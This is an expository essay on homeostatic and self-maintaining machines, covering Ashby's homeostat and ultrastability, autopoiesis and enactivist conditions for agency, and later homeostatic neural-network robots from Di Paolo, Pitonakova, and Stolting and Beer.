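# Homeostatic and self-maintaining machines as candidates for living cognition

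## What do life-based theories of mind require of a machine?

Homeostatic and self-maintaining machines are artificial systems that do some of what organisms do to stay alive. Some hold internal variables within limits. Others find or digest their own fuel, learn from bodily deficits, or repair and extend their bodies. Engineers have built them since the 1940s. They matter to philosophy because, on life-based theories of mind, cognition depends on the kind of organisation found in living things. The best-known of these theories is enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set out in *The Embodied Mind* in 1991. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, the original version of the theory assumes a deep continuity between life and mind, and its defenders contrast living bodies with machines that run only on instructions from outside.

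A thermostat turns up the heating when a water bath cools and turns it down when the bath overheats. A bacterium such as *E. coli* detects whether the sugar around it is getting more or less concentrated as it swims, and changes how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, reverse their rotation. On average, it drifts towards more sugar. An engineer could draw both systems as feedback loops, but enactivists credit only the bacterium with a stake in the result. A cold bath does the thermostat no harm, whereas a bacterium that finds no food loses the energy and material from which it rebuilds itself, and eventually dies.

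### Variables that must stay in range

The oldest concepts for describing this difference come from physiology and from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Homeostasis, which the physiologist Walter Cannon made famous, means keeping internal variables within limits despite disturbance. The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1952) gave the example of blood sugar in *Design for a Brain*. If blood glucose falls below about 0.06 per cent, the tissues starve. As it nears that level, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver turn stored glycogen into glucose, and appetite rises. When there is too much glucose, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles and skin take glucose out of the blood. Above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys also pass the excess into the urine.

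Appetite belongs in this list because Ashby understood homeostasis to include how an animal acts on its surroundings, as well as what happens inside its body. He saw the same principle in a thirsty fish, which only has to swallow, and a thirsty antelope, which has to find a river and a way down to it.

Ashby called a variable essential if it must stay within limits for the system to survive. Blood pressure is essential because a man soon dies if his systolic pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one has no further effect. Ashby wanted a definition that an experimenter could apply without prior knowledge of physiology, so he proposed displacing each variable and observing what happens. Some displacements fade, while others grow and change further variables until the animal is very different from what it was. For example, a rat whose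 pulse stops will soon stop breathing and cool to room temperature.

A system is viable when every essential variable xᵢ is between its lower limit aᵢ and its upper limit bᵢ (aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ). A person with normal temperature and blood sugar but a systolic pressure of 30 is therefore not viable. Behaviour is adaptive, in Ashby's sense, when it keeps the essential variables within these limits. For example, a cat behaves adaptively when it moves closer to a fire that is burning low and further away when the fire burns high.

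In the lecture slides *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) asked how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the organism and, if the organism survives, in what sense the variable was essential. He traced the problem to Ashby's equating adaptation with viability. The problem matters for machines because a designer usually picks both the variable and its limits, and may call a variable essential even though nothing breaks when it leaves them.

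Enough heat will destroy a thermostat. Ashby mentions in passing that if one is assembled with a component reversed, the bath may keep heating, and the theory can set no limit to this without bringing in new topics such as the melting point of the solder. A working thermostat regulates the bath at whatever set-point (target value) its owner chooses, and the state of its own solder has no influence on what it does. Ashby did not treat this as a fundamental difference between machines and animals. He was content to describe thermostats, radar-guided guns and even pendulums as goal-seeking, as long as the term carried no metaphysical implications.

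### Systems that make themselves

Life-based theorists ask for more than regulation, a demand that comes mainly from the work of the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. In the early 1970s they coined the term autopoiesis for the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. With Ricardo Uribe, they presented the idea in English in *Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974), together with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Their fuller definition of 1980, quoted in *Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010), describes a network of processes that produce components, which in turn regenerate the network and mark it off as a unit in space. A bacterium fits this definition because its metabolism turns food into the enzymes and membrane that the metabolism itself depends on.

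Maturana and Varela connected autopoiesis with the older idea of homeostasis by describing an autopoietic machine as a homeostatic system that regulates its own organisation. This connection can mislead, and in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*, Bich and Arnellos object to reading autopoiesis through Ashby because the two frameworks rest on different and often incompatible assumptions. They argue that autopoiesis necessarily involves self-production and intrinsic instability, whereas Ashby's definitions apply to a body whose parts simply last. On their reading, an autopoietic system has no such parts and must keep producing itself to exist.

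Varela later generalised autopoiesis to cover networks that do not manufacture molecules, such as the nervous and immune systems. The general property is operational closure, in which each process in a system depends on and enables other processes in the same system. In *The Enactive Approach*, on The Brains Blog, Thompson describes how to find it. A scientist disturbs each process in turn and draws an arrow from A to B whenever stopping A also stops B. A set of processes is operationally closed if every member has at least one arrow coming from another member and at least one going to another member.

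In a living cell, the metabolic reactions depend on the membrane, because without it the catalysts would diffuse away and the reactions would slow down or stop. The membrane also depends on metabolism, which makes the components that repair it.

A system can be closed in this sense and still depend heavily on the outside world. Plants need sunlight, but the sun lies outside their network because it does not depend on them. The network can also extend beyond the skin. Some insects and spiders breathe underwater from air bubbles trapped in their abdominal hairs, and enactivists count the bubbles as part of the network while the animal is using them.

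Operational closure alone is too weak a requirement, since even the cells of a cellular automaton, a grid of simple units that update by rule, can keep one another in a resting state. Thompson and Di Paolo therefore add precariousness, meaning that each process would stop if the rest of the system stopped sustaining it. Enactivists call a system autonomous when it is both operationally closed and precarious.

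Roboticists use "autonomous" much more loosely, sometimes for any robot that runs without a cable. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) sort uses of the term into two groups. Behavioural autonomy is the ability to act stably and flexibly without outside control. A system has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains itself through its own processes.

### Better and worse

Autopoiesis is all-or-nothing, which is a drawback in a foundation for mind. "Either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not," Varela wrote in 1979, and he ruled out intermediate cases. A starving bacterium is therefore as autopoietic as a well-fed one until it disintegrates. Andreas Weber and Varela argued in 2002 that self-production gives an organism a point of view from which things matter to it, but an all-or-nothing property supports only the distinction between surviving and dying. Swimming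 towards sugar and swimming away from it would be equally good for a cell, as long as it survived both.

Enactivists adopted the remedy proposed in Di Paolo's *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005). A merely robust system absorbs disturbances up to some point and collapses beyond it, and nothing in such a system would distinguish a mild disturbance from a nearly fatal one. Di Paolo adds adaptivity, which means detecting a drift towards the limits of viability and acting to counter it before breakdown. Let d be the distance between the system's present state and the nearest limit. Bare autopoiesis depends only on whether the system is inside its limits (d > 0). An adaptive system also responds to the direction in which d is changing. When d is small and shrinking, the system slows or reverses the decline.

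The bacterium, for example, changes its swimming while it still has reserves, before starvation begins to break it down. Di Paolo described such an action as an event with phases, in which the system senses a negative tendency, starts an adaptive mechanism, reverses the tendency, and then lets the mechanism subside. Because tendencies can be more or less dangerous and responses more or less effective, there are degrees of better and worse for such a system between thriving and death.

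This introduces the notion of a norm, a standard by which a state or action is good or bad for the system itself. Certain bacteria move toward sucrose and away from heavy metals. Thompson argues that sucrose is food because a cell's metabolism can use it, not because of its chemistry alone. Such a cell can make a mistake by moving away from sucrose, whereas a planet cannot make a mistake in how it responds to gravity. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) similarly describes the step from physics to agency as replacing events with actions, laws with norms, and equilibria with goals.

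Some people who accept autopoiesis don't use this vocabulary. Maturana kept purpose and value out of his explanations of living things, and *Living systems* compares his approach with the enactive one on that question. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) acknowledge that their theory extends the original framework and perhaps departs from it.

### Three conditions on agency

The most usable test from this work is for agency, the capacity to act rather than merely undergo events. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complained that roboticists called almost anything that moved around an arena an agent, and they set three conditions, all of which a genuine agent must meet.

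Individuality requires a system to set its own boundary with its surroundings. A cell does so by regenerating its membrane and metabolism. With a robot, an observer decides what belongs to it, either because the parts are bolted together or because the whole does a job that someone finds useful. Barandiaran and colleagues draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artefact gets its identity from people, while an organism's identity is its own. They add that an account of agency cannot rest on identity assigned by an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer to assign its identity, and so on without end.

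Asymmetry between agent and environment, or interactional asymmetry, requires that the system be an active source of what passes between the two. This is harder to pin down than it looks. One might say that the agent supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind, and gliding is still something that the bird does. One might look instead for statistical signs of which side is driving the other. Yet someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it have nearly the same trajectory, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on a weaker criterion, which they write as follows:

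dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, since each side changes with the other. The asymmetry comes from Δp, because the system changes a few of the conditions during some interval T. The diver's leg muscles, for example, replace firm ground with free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The formula is admittedly incomplete, because a modeller often has some choice about whether to treat something as a condition or a variable.

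Normativity, the remaining condition, requires that the system regulate the interaction according to norms that arise from its own organisation. The authors test all three against simple cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
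| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the bacterium, Barandiaran and colleagues specify swimming that depends on the cell's metabolism, because they think a subsystem that applies a fixed norm regardless of the state of the whole system acts on it like an outside constraint. They leave open what this implies for reflexes, which are useful to an animal but may run independently of the rest of its body.

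Under their definition, life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Other self-sustaining networks might qualify, and they suggest habits and patterns of neural activity as candidates. They exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function someone else has set. Other theorists in the tradition are more permissive about cognition. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart distinguish it from autopoiesis, so they can call some artificial agents cognitive even though those agents do not produce themselves.

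### Five questions for a machine

Theorists disagree about how much of this organisation a mind needs, and a machine may have some parts of it but not others, so it helps to consider each part separately.

1. **Does it regulate variables on which its survival depends?** The thermostat regulates the bath and ignores its own solder.
2. **Does it obtain its own energy?** A bacterium swims to its fuel and breaks it down. A gas thermostat controls a flame that burns only while someone else keeps up the supply.
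3. **Does it make or replace its own parts?** Holding a temperature steady does not count, however skilfully a machine does it. The parts in question are the ones that do the regulating.
4. **Would its processes stop without one another?** Thompson's procedure of disturbing a process and seeing what else stops applies to machines as well as to cells.
5. **Is anything good or bad for it, and not only for its designer?** A cold bath is bad for whoever wanted it warm. For an enactivist to say that something is bad for the machine, the standard has to come from the way in which the machine keeps itself going.

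## How did Ashby's homeostat adapt?

A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may walk almost into it, spit at it, dab at it with a paw, or crouch and stalk it. Later it settles at a distance where the fire warms it without burning it. Ashby wanted to know what sort of mechanism could change in this way, since nobody adjusts the kitten's nerves from outside. More activity would not explain the change. In *Design for a Brain*, he remarks that a car with a full tank and no driver will probably wreck itself sooner than one that stands still.

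Ashby proposed a principle he called ultrastability and built a machine, the homeostat, to demonstrate it. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) dates the machine's completion to March 1948.

### Four needles and four switches

The homeostat had four identical units. Each had a pivoted magnet on top, and a needle showed the magnet's angle. A wire on the magnet dipped into a small trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage on the wire depended on where the magnet pointed. A vacuum tube turned this voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the needle's distance from the centre. The current ran through coils in the other three units, which pushed their magnets one way or the other. A fourth coil in each unit carried that unit's own output back to it.

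On its way into a coil, each current passed through a commutator, which set its direction, and a potentiometer, which set how much of it got through. Together they gave every connection a signed weight. The needles then moved according to this equation:

d²xᵢ/dt² = h(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄) − j(dxᵢ/dt)

Here xᵢ is the deviation of needle i from the centre, aᵢₖ is the weight on the current from unit k to unit i, h is the strength of the coils, and j is the drag. Each needle's acceleration is a weighted sum of all the needle positions, minus drag. If the magnets are light and the drag is heavy, the needles build up almost no momentum, and with a suitable unit of time the equation simplifies to dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄.

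A single unit connected only to itself obeys dx/dt = ax, where x is the needle's displacement from the centre and a is the weight of the connection, so x(t) = x(0)eᵃᵗ. If a is negative, a displaced needle returns to the centre. If a is positive, it accelerates away until it reaches the end of its travel. With four units, the needles return to the centre only if every eigenvalue of the matrix of sixteen weights has a negative real part, so whether a given weight is suitable depends on the others. Ashby gives an example of three variables that are stable individually and in every pair but unstable when all three are connected.

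This interaction between needles and currents is the fast feedback loop. Ashby added a slow one by routing inputs through a stepping switch in each unit. Each switch had 25 positions that gave different weights, with values taken from a published table of random numbers. When a needle swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch moved to the next position every two or three seconds for as long as the needle stayed that far out. The four switches together allowed 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

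The needle's angle represents an essential variable, and 45 degrees is its limit. The relay detects only that a needle has passed this limit, and nothing in either loop represents a solution.

### A reversed connection

In one run Ashby used two units. Unit 1 acted on unit 2 through a connection he set by hand, and unit 2 acted on unit 1 through a connection that unit 1's switch controlled. The pair was stable at the start, and when he pushed unit 2's needle aside, both needles came back to the centre.

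Then Ashby reversed the hand-set connection. Disturbances had been returning around the loop with their sign changed, which cancelled them, but now they returned with the same sign and grew. The needles ran past their limits, and unit 1's switch stepped. The first new position happened to stop the runaway.

Ashby pushed needle 2 again to see what had changed. Before the reversal, pushing needle 2 up had moved needle 1 up, but now it moved needle 1 down. The switch had landed on a weight of the opposite sign, which compensated for the reversal. When he reversed the connection a second time, the switch took three steps to restore stability. He compared this with a rat that has learned to turn right for food and is then put in a maze where the food is on the left.

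An ordinary automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will increase every roll and never correct itself. In Ashby's comparison, a homeostat in its place would make the same mistake only until the roll grew large enough to start the switches stepping.

He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. In one test he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. This made a stable system of three units unstable, and the switches stepped until it settled again. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new weights were stable only with the fibre in place.

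### The principle of ultrastability

Ashby states the principle in terms of fields. A field is the set of paths that the main variables (here the needle angles) would follow from every starting point while the switches stay where they are. A critical state makes a switch step, which replaces the field with another. An ultrastable system keeps changing fields until it reaches one that does not lead it to a critical state. If the critical states surround a region, as the 45-degree limits do, the system therefore ends up with a field that is stable within that region. If each new field has an independent probability p of being stable, the search takes 1/p trials on average.

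A field can survive this test by luck if it has one safe path among many dangerous ones and the system happens to be on it. Ashby argued that small random disturbances, which affect every real system, will sooner or later push the system off such a path and set the switches stepping again. The fields that last are therefore mostly those with a resting point well away from the edge of the safe range.

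Ashby thought that organisms work in the same way, and his first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. The biologist Herbert Jennings had directed a stream of carmine grains at one. It bent aside, then briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, then contracted into its tube. After many contractions it broke its attachment and swam away to make a new tube. Ashby reasoned that if *Stentor* is ultrastable, its critical states must lie closer to normal than the extremes that would kill it, so that its behaviour changes before it reaches those extremes.

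Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can leave its limits without killing the organism. Part of the answer is that the variable crosses a warning limit before it reaches the fatal one. The homeostat has a warning limit, at 45 degrees, but no fatal limit beyond it.

Ashby's proposal about living organisms rested mostly on inference. He argued that if a determinate system behaves regularly in one way and then regularly in another, something in it must have jumped from one fixed value to another, as his switches did. He admitted that there was almost no direct evidence of such parts in living organisms, and added that as far as he knew, nobody had looked for them systematically.

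### Two to the power of a thousand

The homeostat fails against sudden dangers. Ashby imagined a needle position that seemed harmless but released a powerful spring, which dragged the magnets away from the centre. The machine would not avoid that position, because its switches respond only after a limit has been crossed. Animals have the same weakness with tasteless poisons and well-made traps. He also cited a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against a hot stove.

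Ashby counted these shared failures in the machine's favour, since he wanted to copy the brain, not improve on it. They are rather weak support, because any device that learns from its errors will fail when the first error is fatal.

Other failures are specific to the homeostat. It cannot partly succeed, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs from day to day. If it adapts to one environment and then another, it generally has to adapt to the first again from scratch, while a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two.

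One solution is to wait for a setting that suits both environments. Ashby showed that this can work when he reversed a connection from time to time until the switches reached a position that was stable either way. But if each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and finding a setting for one environment takes a second, finding one that suits twenty environments would take about 3.2 billion centuries.

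Adaptation also becomes very slow if many parts must all succeed on the same trial. With 1,000 parts, each having an even chance of success on every trial, the probability that all succeed together is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. Ashby put this at about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries at one trial a second. If the parts instead settle one at a time, with each success kept while the next part tries, each part needs two trials on average, and the whole process takes about 2,000 trials, or 33 minutes. If all the parts try in parallel and each keeps its success, the last one settles after about 11 trials on average.

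Each part has the same chance of success in every case, and the cases differ only in whether successes are kept. Ashby illustrated this with a crystal growing in a solution. A visible crystal could never form if billions of molecules had to fall into place at the same moment, but one can grow because each molecule that joins correctly stays put while others arrive.

An organism's parts cannot be entirely separate, however. Whether a movement of the tongue is right, for example, depends on whether the teeth are parting or closing. Ashby needed parts that were independent enough to settle separately but connected enough to cooperate. He called a system of such parts a multistable system.

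Ashby's multistable system consists of many ultrastable systems joined through their main variables, which may each stay constant for some of the time. Each subsystem has its own switches, which respond only to its variables and change only its connections. While the variables linking two subsystems are constant, neither subsystem affects the other, and each can settle on its own. When those variables change, the two subsystems form one larger ultrastable system, and each adapts to the other as an animal adapts to its surroundings. Ashby expected the nervous system to contain many such variables, because a cell that responds only to inputs above some threshold will often stay constant.

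This also explains how old learning could survive new learning. What Ashby called a wall of constancies must separate the variables that an old habit uses from the switches that the new learning changes. The wall is a set of variables that stay constant while the habit is in use.

Ashby demonstrated part of the idea on three units. Bars across two of the troughs ensured that unit 1 interacted with unit 2 when its needle was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The first step of unit 1's switch made it stable with unit 2 but not with unit 3. The second made it stable with unit 3 but not with unit 2, the third also failed to solve the problem, and the fourth made it stable with both.

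A three-unit homeostat is much simpler than a brain, and the remedy for larger systems helps only if few of their variables are active at once. By Ashby's theorem, a system of N variables of which only k are active on average is as hard to stabilise as a fully connected system of k variables. The reduction in difficulty is enormous when k is small and disappears as k approaches N. The environment must therefore also divide into largely independent parts.

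Ashby argued that the problems an environment poses can usually be divided into parts. A single-celled *Paramecium* in a pond meets the surface film, a warm patch, the juice of a crushed stem and a mass of bacteria, mostly one after another. A learner driver can practise steering on an empty road and changing gear on a bench before having to combine them on a corner. Loose connections inside the machine do not help when a problem cannot be divided into parts.

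### Homeostats on wheels and in simulation

Ashby had speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light. Battle built one as a small robot with two motors, each driven by its own homeostat unit. The units were not directly connected, so one could affect the other only by moving the robot. Four photocells gave the direction of a single lamp and an estimate of its brightness. Every three seconds, the controller checked whether the light had become too dim or a motor output had reached its limit, and if so, it drew new random weights. Battle counted a set of weights as stable if it lasted a minute.

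The robot found many stable settings, but in a lot of them it just spun on the spot, which kept the light level constant and fully satisfied the rule. In the most interesting solution, the robot drove backwards around the lamp about once every 6.7 seconds, and the light never fell below its minimum.

Battle designed much of the rest. He fixed six of the controller's ten weights and left four to the random search. When the robot hit the lamp, a built-in routine reversed it for one second before it drew new weights. When it strayed too far, another routine returned it to a preset distance and direction. The experiment shows that random search over a few weights can produce sustained movement around a goal, with designed routines to handle collisions and straying.

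Other successors have replaced the random stepping, including robots with evolved neural networks and Yoshida's agents, which learn to keep their internal state in range. In *Ultrastable Neuroendocrine Robot Controller*, Pitonakova (2013) kept the randomness but made it local to each cell of the controller. Artificial neurons and hormone-producing glands control a simulated wheeled robot, and each of these cells is ultrastable by itself.

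When a neuron's activity stays outside its target range, a quantity called irritation builds up. When irritation reaches a threshold, each of the neuron's outgoing weights may change by a small random amount, which tends to be larger when activity is higher. A weight that has just changed is certain to change again at the next trigger, but the probability falls with the time since its last change, to a minimum of 20 per cent after about 167 seconds. Connections that work are therefore likely to last. This partly provides the gradual improvement and retention of partial successes that the homeostat lacked.

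In 50 runs, the share of time the robots spent hitting obstacles fell from about 20 per cent to about 5 per cent during the first trial, and averaged 3.19 per cent in the next. Pitonakova then reversed the motors, so every learned turn went the wrong way. The median share rose to 8.32 per cent over the next six minutes and fell to 1.83 per cent over the six minutes after that. Robots with normal motors had a median of 2.79 per cent.

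The method failed under strong sensory noise. At the highest level Pitonakova tried, the neurons that detect obstacles were constantly so active that no set of weights could quiet them, and the robots still spent more than 6 per cent of their time hitting obstacles. Robots that had met few obstacles early on also tended to avoid them poorly later, since there had been few errors to trigger change.

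The full version of the controller also had to collect minerals and recharge. It used an appetite hormone that gave food priority when energy ran low. Moderately strong noise reduced its mineral collecting, and adaptation mostly failed to restore it. The appetite gland became unstable when food was unavailable for a long time, which is when an animal would most need the gland.

Pitonakova also gave the robot an emergency energy supply while the glands configured themselves, because a badly set gland might have let the battery run out before it began to work. Pitonakova traces the controller's main problems to constants the designer had chosen, and acknowledges that a person still has to specify what each cell should keep steady.

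### Only a way of coming to rest?

The neurophysiologist Grey Walter, who built wandering robot "tortoises", nicknamed the homeostat *Machina sopora*, the sleeping machine. It moved only when something disturbed it, and then it came to rest again.

Ashby had partly conceded this objection in the preface to *Design for a Brain*. He granted that a tendency towards stability would mean little if the system were inert, but argued that in a system as active as the brain, it means that the system preserves itself "through active and complex behaviour". He later added that an animal may spend only a few moments searching for a stable field, but it then uses that field for much of its life.

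Ashby's definition of stability supports him, because it counts a path as stable if it never leaves the region, even if it never stops. Battle's orbiting robot moves constantly and is stable in this sense. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook page on his work, proposes replacing his word "equilibrium" with "attractor", the modern term for whatever pattern a system settles into, which may be a cycle. Walter's joke is still fair to the homeostat itself, because its resting state, as Ashby acknowledged, is always at the centre.

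The dispute has since moved into philosophy. Stefano Franchi saw the homeostat as support for the view that living things are passive and heteronomous, meaning governed from outside. A commentary on his article, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, agrees that the homeostat is passive and heteronomous but denies that living things are, and blames heteronomy for the persistent failure to build life-like agents. Another, *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive*, objects that Ashby was studying adaptation, which is a separate subject from autonomy.

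The homeostat only has to correct disturbances, but an animal also has to replace what it constantly uses up. The title of the second commentary points to this difference, which matters most here. A homeostat with stable weights and its needles at the centre can stay that way indefinitely without doing anything. An animal's blood sugar falls even when nothing disturbs the animal, because living uses it up.

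### What the homeostat lacks

The homeostat regulates its needles well, but its survival does not depend on their positions. A needle can sit at the end of its travel while the switch goes on stepping, and the machine loses no parts. Ashby decided that the needles should count as essential, and critics have complained that the designers of many later robots made the same kind of decision for their machines.

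The homeostat did not obtain its own energy. An outside supply powered its valves, and Ashby's theory deliberately leaves energy out. He pointed out that when every part has power freely available, control need not follow the direction of energy flow. Leaving energy out simplifies the study of control, but it also removes the need that drives a bacterium towards sugar.

The machine makes none of its parts. Its switches select among weights that Ashby wired in, and stepping them could not replace a burned-out valve.

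Thompson's procedure of stopping one process to see what else stops shows fairly clearly that the homeostat's needles do not keep one another going, although they influence one another in closed loops. Ashby notes that one, two or three units make an ultrastable system just as four do, so an experimenter can remove a unit and still have a working homeostat. Cutting the power stops everything, but the needles do not sustain the power supply.

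That leaves the question of whether anything is good or bad for the machine itself. The slow loop treats 44 degrees and zero alike, even if the needle at 44 degrees is drifting outwards, so it lacks the response to a worsening trend that Di Paolo's adaptivity requires. The limit is also arbitrary, because Ashby could have wired the relays to close near the centre and open at the edges. The switches would then have stepped until all four needles stayed jammed at the ends of their travel, which would not have harmed the machine.

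## Can robots with self-regulating neurons recover from new disruptions?

The homeostat regulated four needles that Ashby had decided to treat as essential. A nervous system has far more variables to regulate, and real neurons regulate their own activity. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) applied this idea to simulated robots whose neurons change their connections only when their activity leaves a set range. Di Paolo evolved the robots to approach lights and then swapped their left and right light sensors, which had never happened during evolution. The robots stopped reaching the lights, but many recovered after a long period of failure.

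### Neurons with limits

The robot has a circular body with two well-separated light sensors. A continuous-time recurrent neural network controls it, which means that signals can travel around loops of neurons and that the neurons' states change smoothly. In the standard form of such a network, neuron i obeys two equations:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢzⱼ + Iᵢ

zᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(yᵢ + bᵢ)))

Here yᵢ is the neuron's activation and zᵢ is its firing rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The weight wⱼᵢ sets how strongly neuron j affects neuron i, Iᵢ is any input from the sensors, bᵢ is a constant called the bias, and τᵢ sets how slowly the neuron responds. Without input, the activation decays to zero.

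The firing rate follows an S-shaped curve, so a neuron is sensitive only near the middle of its range. Raising yᵢ + bᵢ from 0 to 1 increases the firing rate from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases the rate only from 0.993 to 0.998. Williams (2006), in *Homeostatic Adaptive Networks*, calls a neuron at either end of the curve saturated. Its output hardly changes whatever input it receives, so it blocks signals and plays no part in the network's dynamics.

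Di Paolo gave each connection a Hebbian learning rule, meaning one that changes the weight according to the joint activity of the two neurons it connects. The rule operates only when the receiving neuron is too active or too quiet. In outline, the change in a weight is:

Δwⱼᵢ = p(yᵢ) · Hⱼᵢ(zⱼ, zᵢ)

H is the learning rule for that connection, and p is a factor called plastic facilitation. Inside the neuron's bounds, p is zero and the weight stays the same. Outside them, p is positive or negative and the weight changes. Each neuron therefore works much like a small homeostat, except that its changes follow a rule rather than coming from a table of random numbers. Everything in the formula is local to the connection, and no neuron receives a signal about whether the robot is getting closer to the light.

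Brains seem to regulate their neurons differently. When a neuron fires too little, the calcium inside it falls, which triggers changes in its ion channels that make it more excitable. Over hours or days, cultured cortical neurons also scale all their excitatory inputs down when they fire too much and up when they fire too little. Both processes oppose the original change in firing, whereas Hebbian rules tend to amplify it, because a strengthened connection makes the two neurons fire together more, which strengthens the connection again. Williams points out that neuroscientists think homeostatic regulation exists partly to prevent this runaway strengthening, and that Di Paolo used the Hebbian process itself as the regulator.

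### Swapping the eyes

Di Paolo designed the networks with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Robots scored points for approaching a series of lights and for keeping their neurons within bounds. He then ran the evolved robots through several hundred more lights to weed out any whose behaviour slowly drifted, and tested the stable ones with swapped sensors.

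A simple steering rule shows why the swap is so disruptive. Let θ be the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the light, and suppose the robot turns towards whichever sensor is brighter, so that dθ/dt = −k sin θ for some positive k. Any small error in heading shrinks, and the robot ends up facing the light (θ = 0). Swapping the sensors reverses the sign, so dθ/dt = k sin θ, and small errors grow until the robot faces directly away from the light. The evolved networks are more complicated, but they faced the same kind of problem, as did Ashby's homeostat when he reversed one of its connections.

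According to Williams, about half of the stable controllers recovered. Their recovery time grew linearly with the time of the swap, so a robot that had spent longer with normal vision took longer to adapt. Robots also eventually recovered from other disruptions, such as changes that made one sensor or motor stronger than its partner. Di Paolo described the results as promising but preliminary.

A purely random search like the homeostat's would take equally long on average no matter when the swap came. Since recovery time was linked to age, the older robots must have retained something from before the swap, presumably in weights that the learning rules had already altered.

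### Why failure should disturb a neuron

The learning rules contain nothing about lights, so it is not obvious why they should lead a robot back to one. Di Paolo hypothesised that evolution makes internal stability and successful behaviour depend on each other. While an evolved robot approaches lights, its neurons stay within bounds under the pattern of stimulation its sensors receive. After the swap, the robot moves differently, so the pattern changes and pushes some neurons out of bounds. Their connections then change, which makes the robot move differently again. These changes can stop only when all the neurons are back within bounds. If that happens only when the robot is approaching lights, it will end up approaching them.

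That condition may not hold, as the four possible combinations show:

| | All neurons within bounds | Some neurons out of bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches lights | Weights stay fixed and the behaviour lasts | Weights change and may spoil the behaviour |
| Robot misses lights | Weights stay fixed and the failure lasts | Weights change and the search continues |

Evolution in this experiment favoured robots that reached lights and kept their neurons within bounds. A robot that missed a light still earned points if its neurons stayed within bounds. Any tendency for neurons to leave their bounds when a robot missed a light was therefore a by-product of selection for something else. Di Paolo reports that losing the light disturbed the neurons in most cases, but not all.

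The robot can get stuck if it travels into the dark. With no light on its sensors, its input stops varying, and the network may settle into a constant state. If every neuron is within bounds in that state, the learning rules switch off, and the robot keeps going the wrong way.

Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo later worked on this weakness. They selected networks that stayed within bounds during the desired behaviour and went outside them otherwise, which makes a network less likely to remain stable while failing. They also made the weights change when sensory input was absent, so that the network's activity would not die down, and took measures to keep weights from sticking at their extreme values. These networks performed much better than ones selected only for being stable while they succeeded, and adapted better to bodily changes they had never experienced. The improvement makes internal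 stability look less powerful as a principle, because the designers had to select for instability during failure as well as stability during success.

Di Paolo and Iizuka also used the idea to study preference. In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* (2007), they discuss a model in which neurons have separate regions of stable activity, and evolution links these regions to two different ways of approaching lights. The simulated agent keeps to one behaviour for long periods and sometimes switches to the other. Its neural activity and its movements constrain each other, so the preference is not stored in a component that issues instructions. The pair had also modelled an agent that gives itself instructions, which they present as an example of how fragile a model becomes when it treats autonomy as the function of one part.

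### When local regulation preserves a whole pattern

The same difficulty arises in real nervous systems. A neuron can regulate its average activity, but an animal often needs its neurons to fire in a certain order. If three neurons fire in the repeating order A, B, C, each has the same average activity as it would in the order A, C, B, so a neuron that detects only its own average cannot distinguish the two orders.

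In *When Can Activity-Dependent Homeostatic Plasticity Maintain Circuit-Level Dynamic Properties*, Stolting and Beer (2025) studied this problem in models of the pyloric circuit, which produces a three-phase rhythm in the crustacean stomach. They optimised 100 networks to fire in the right order, using the same general type of network as Di Paolo. They then put two parameters of each network under homeostatic control. Each parameter changed slowly, depending on whether its neuron's average activity was above or below a target range. For every network, they searched ten times for a target range and an averaging period that would restore the rhythm after a disturbance to the two parameters. The resulting mechanisms succeeded to varying degrees.

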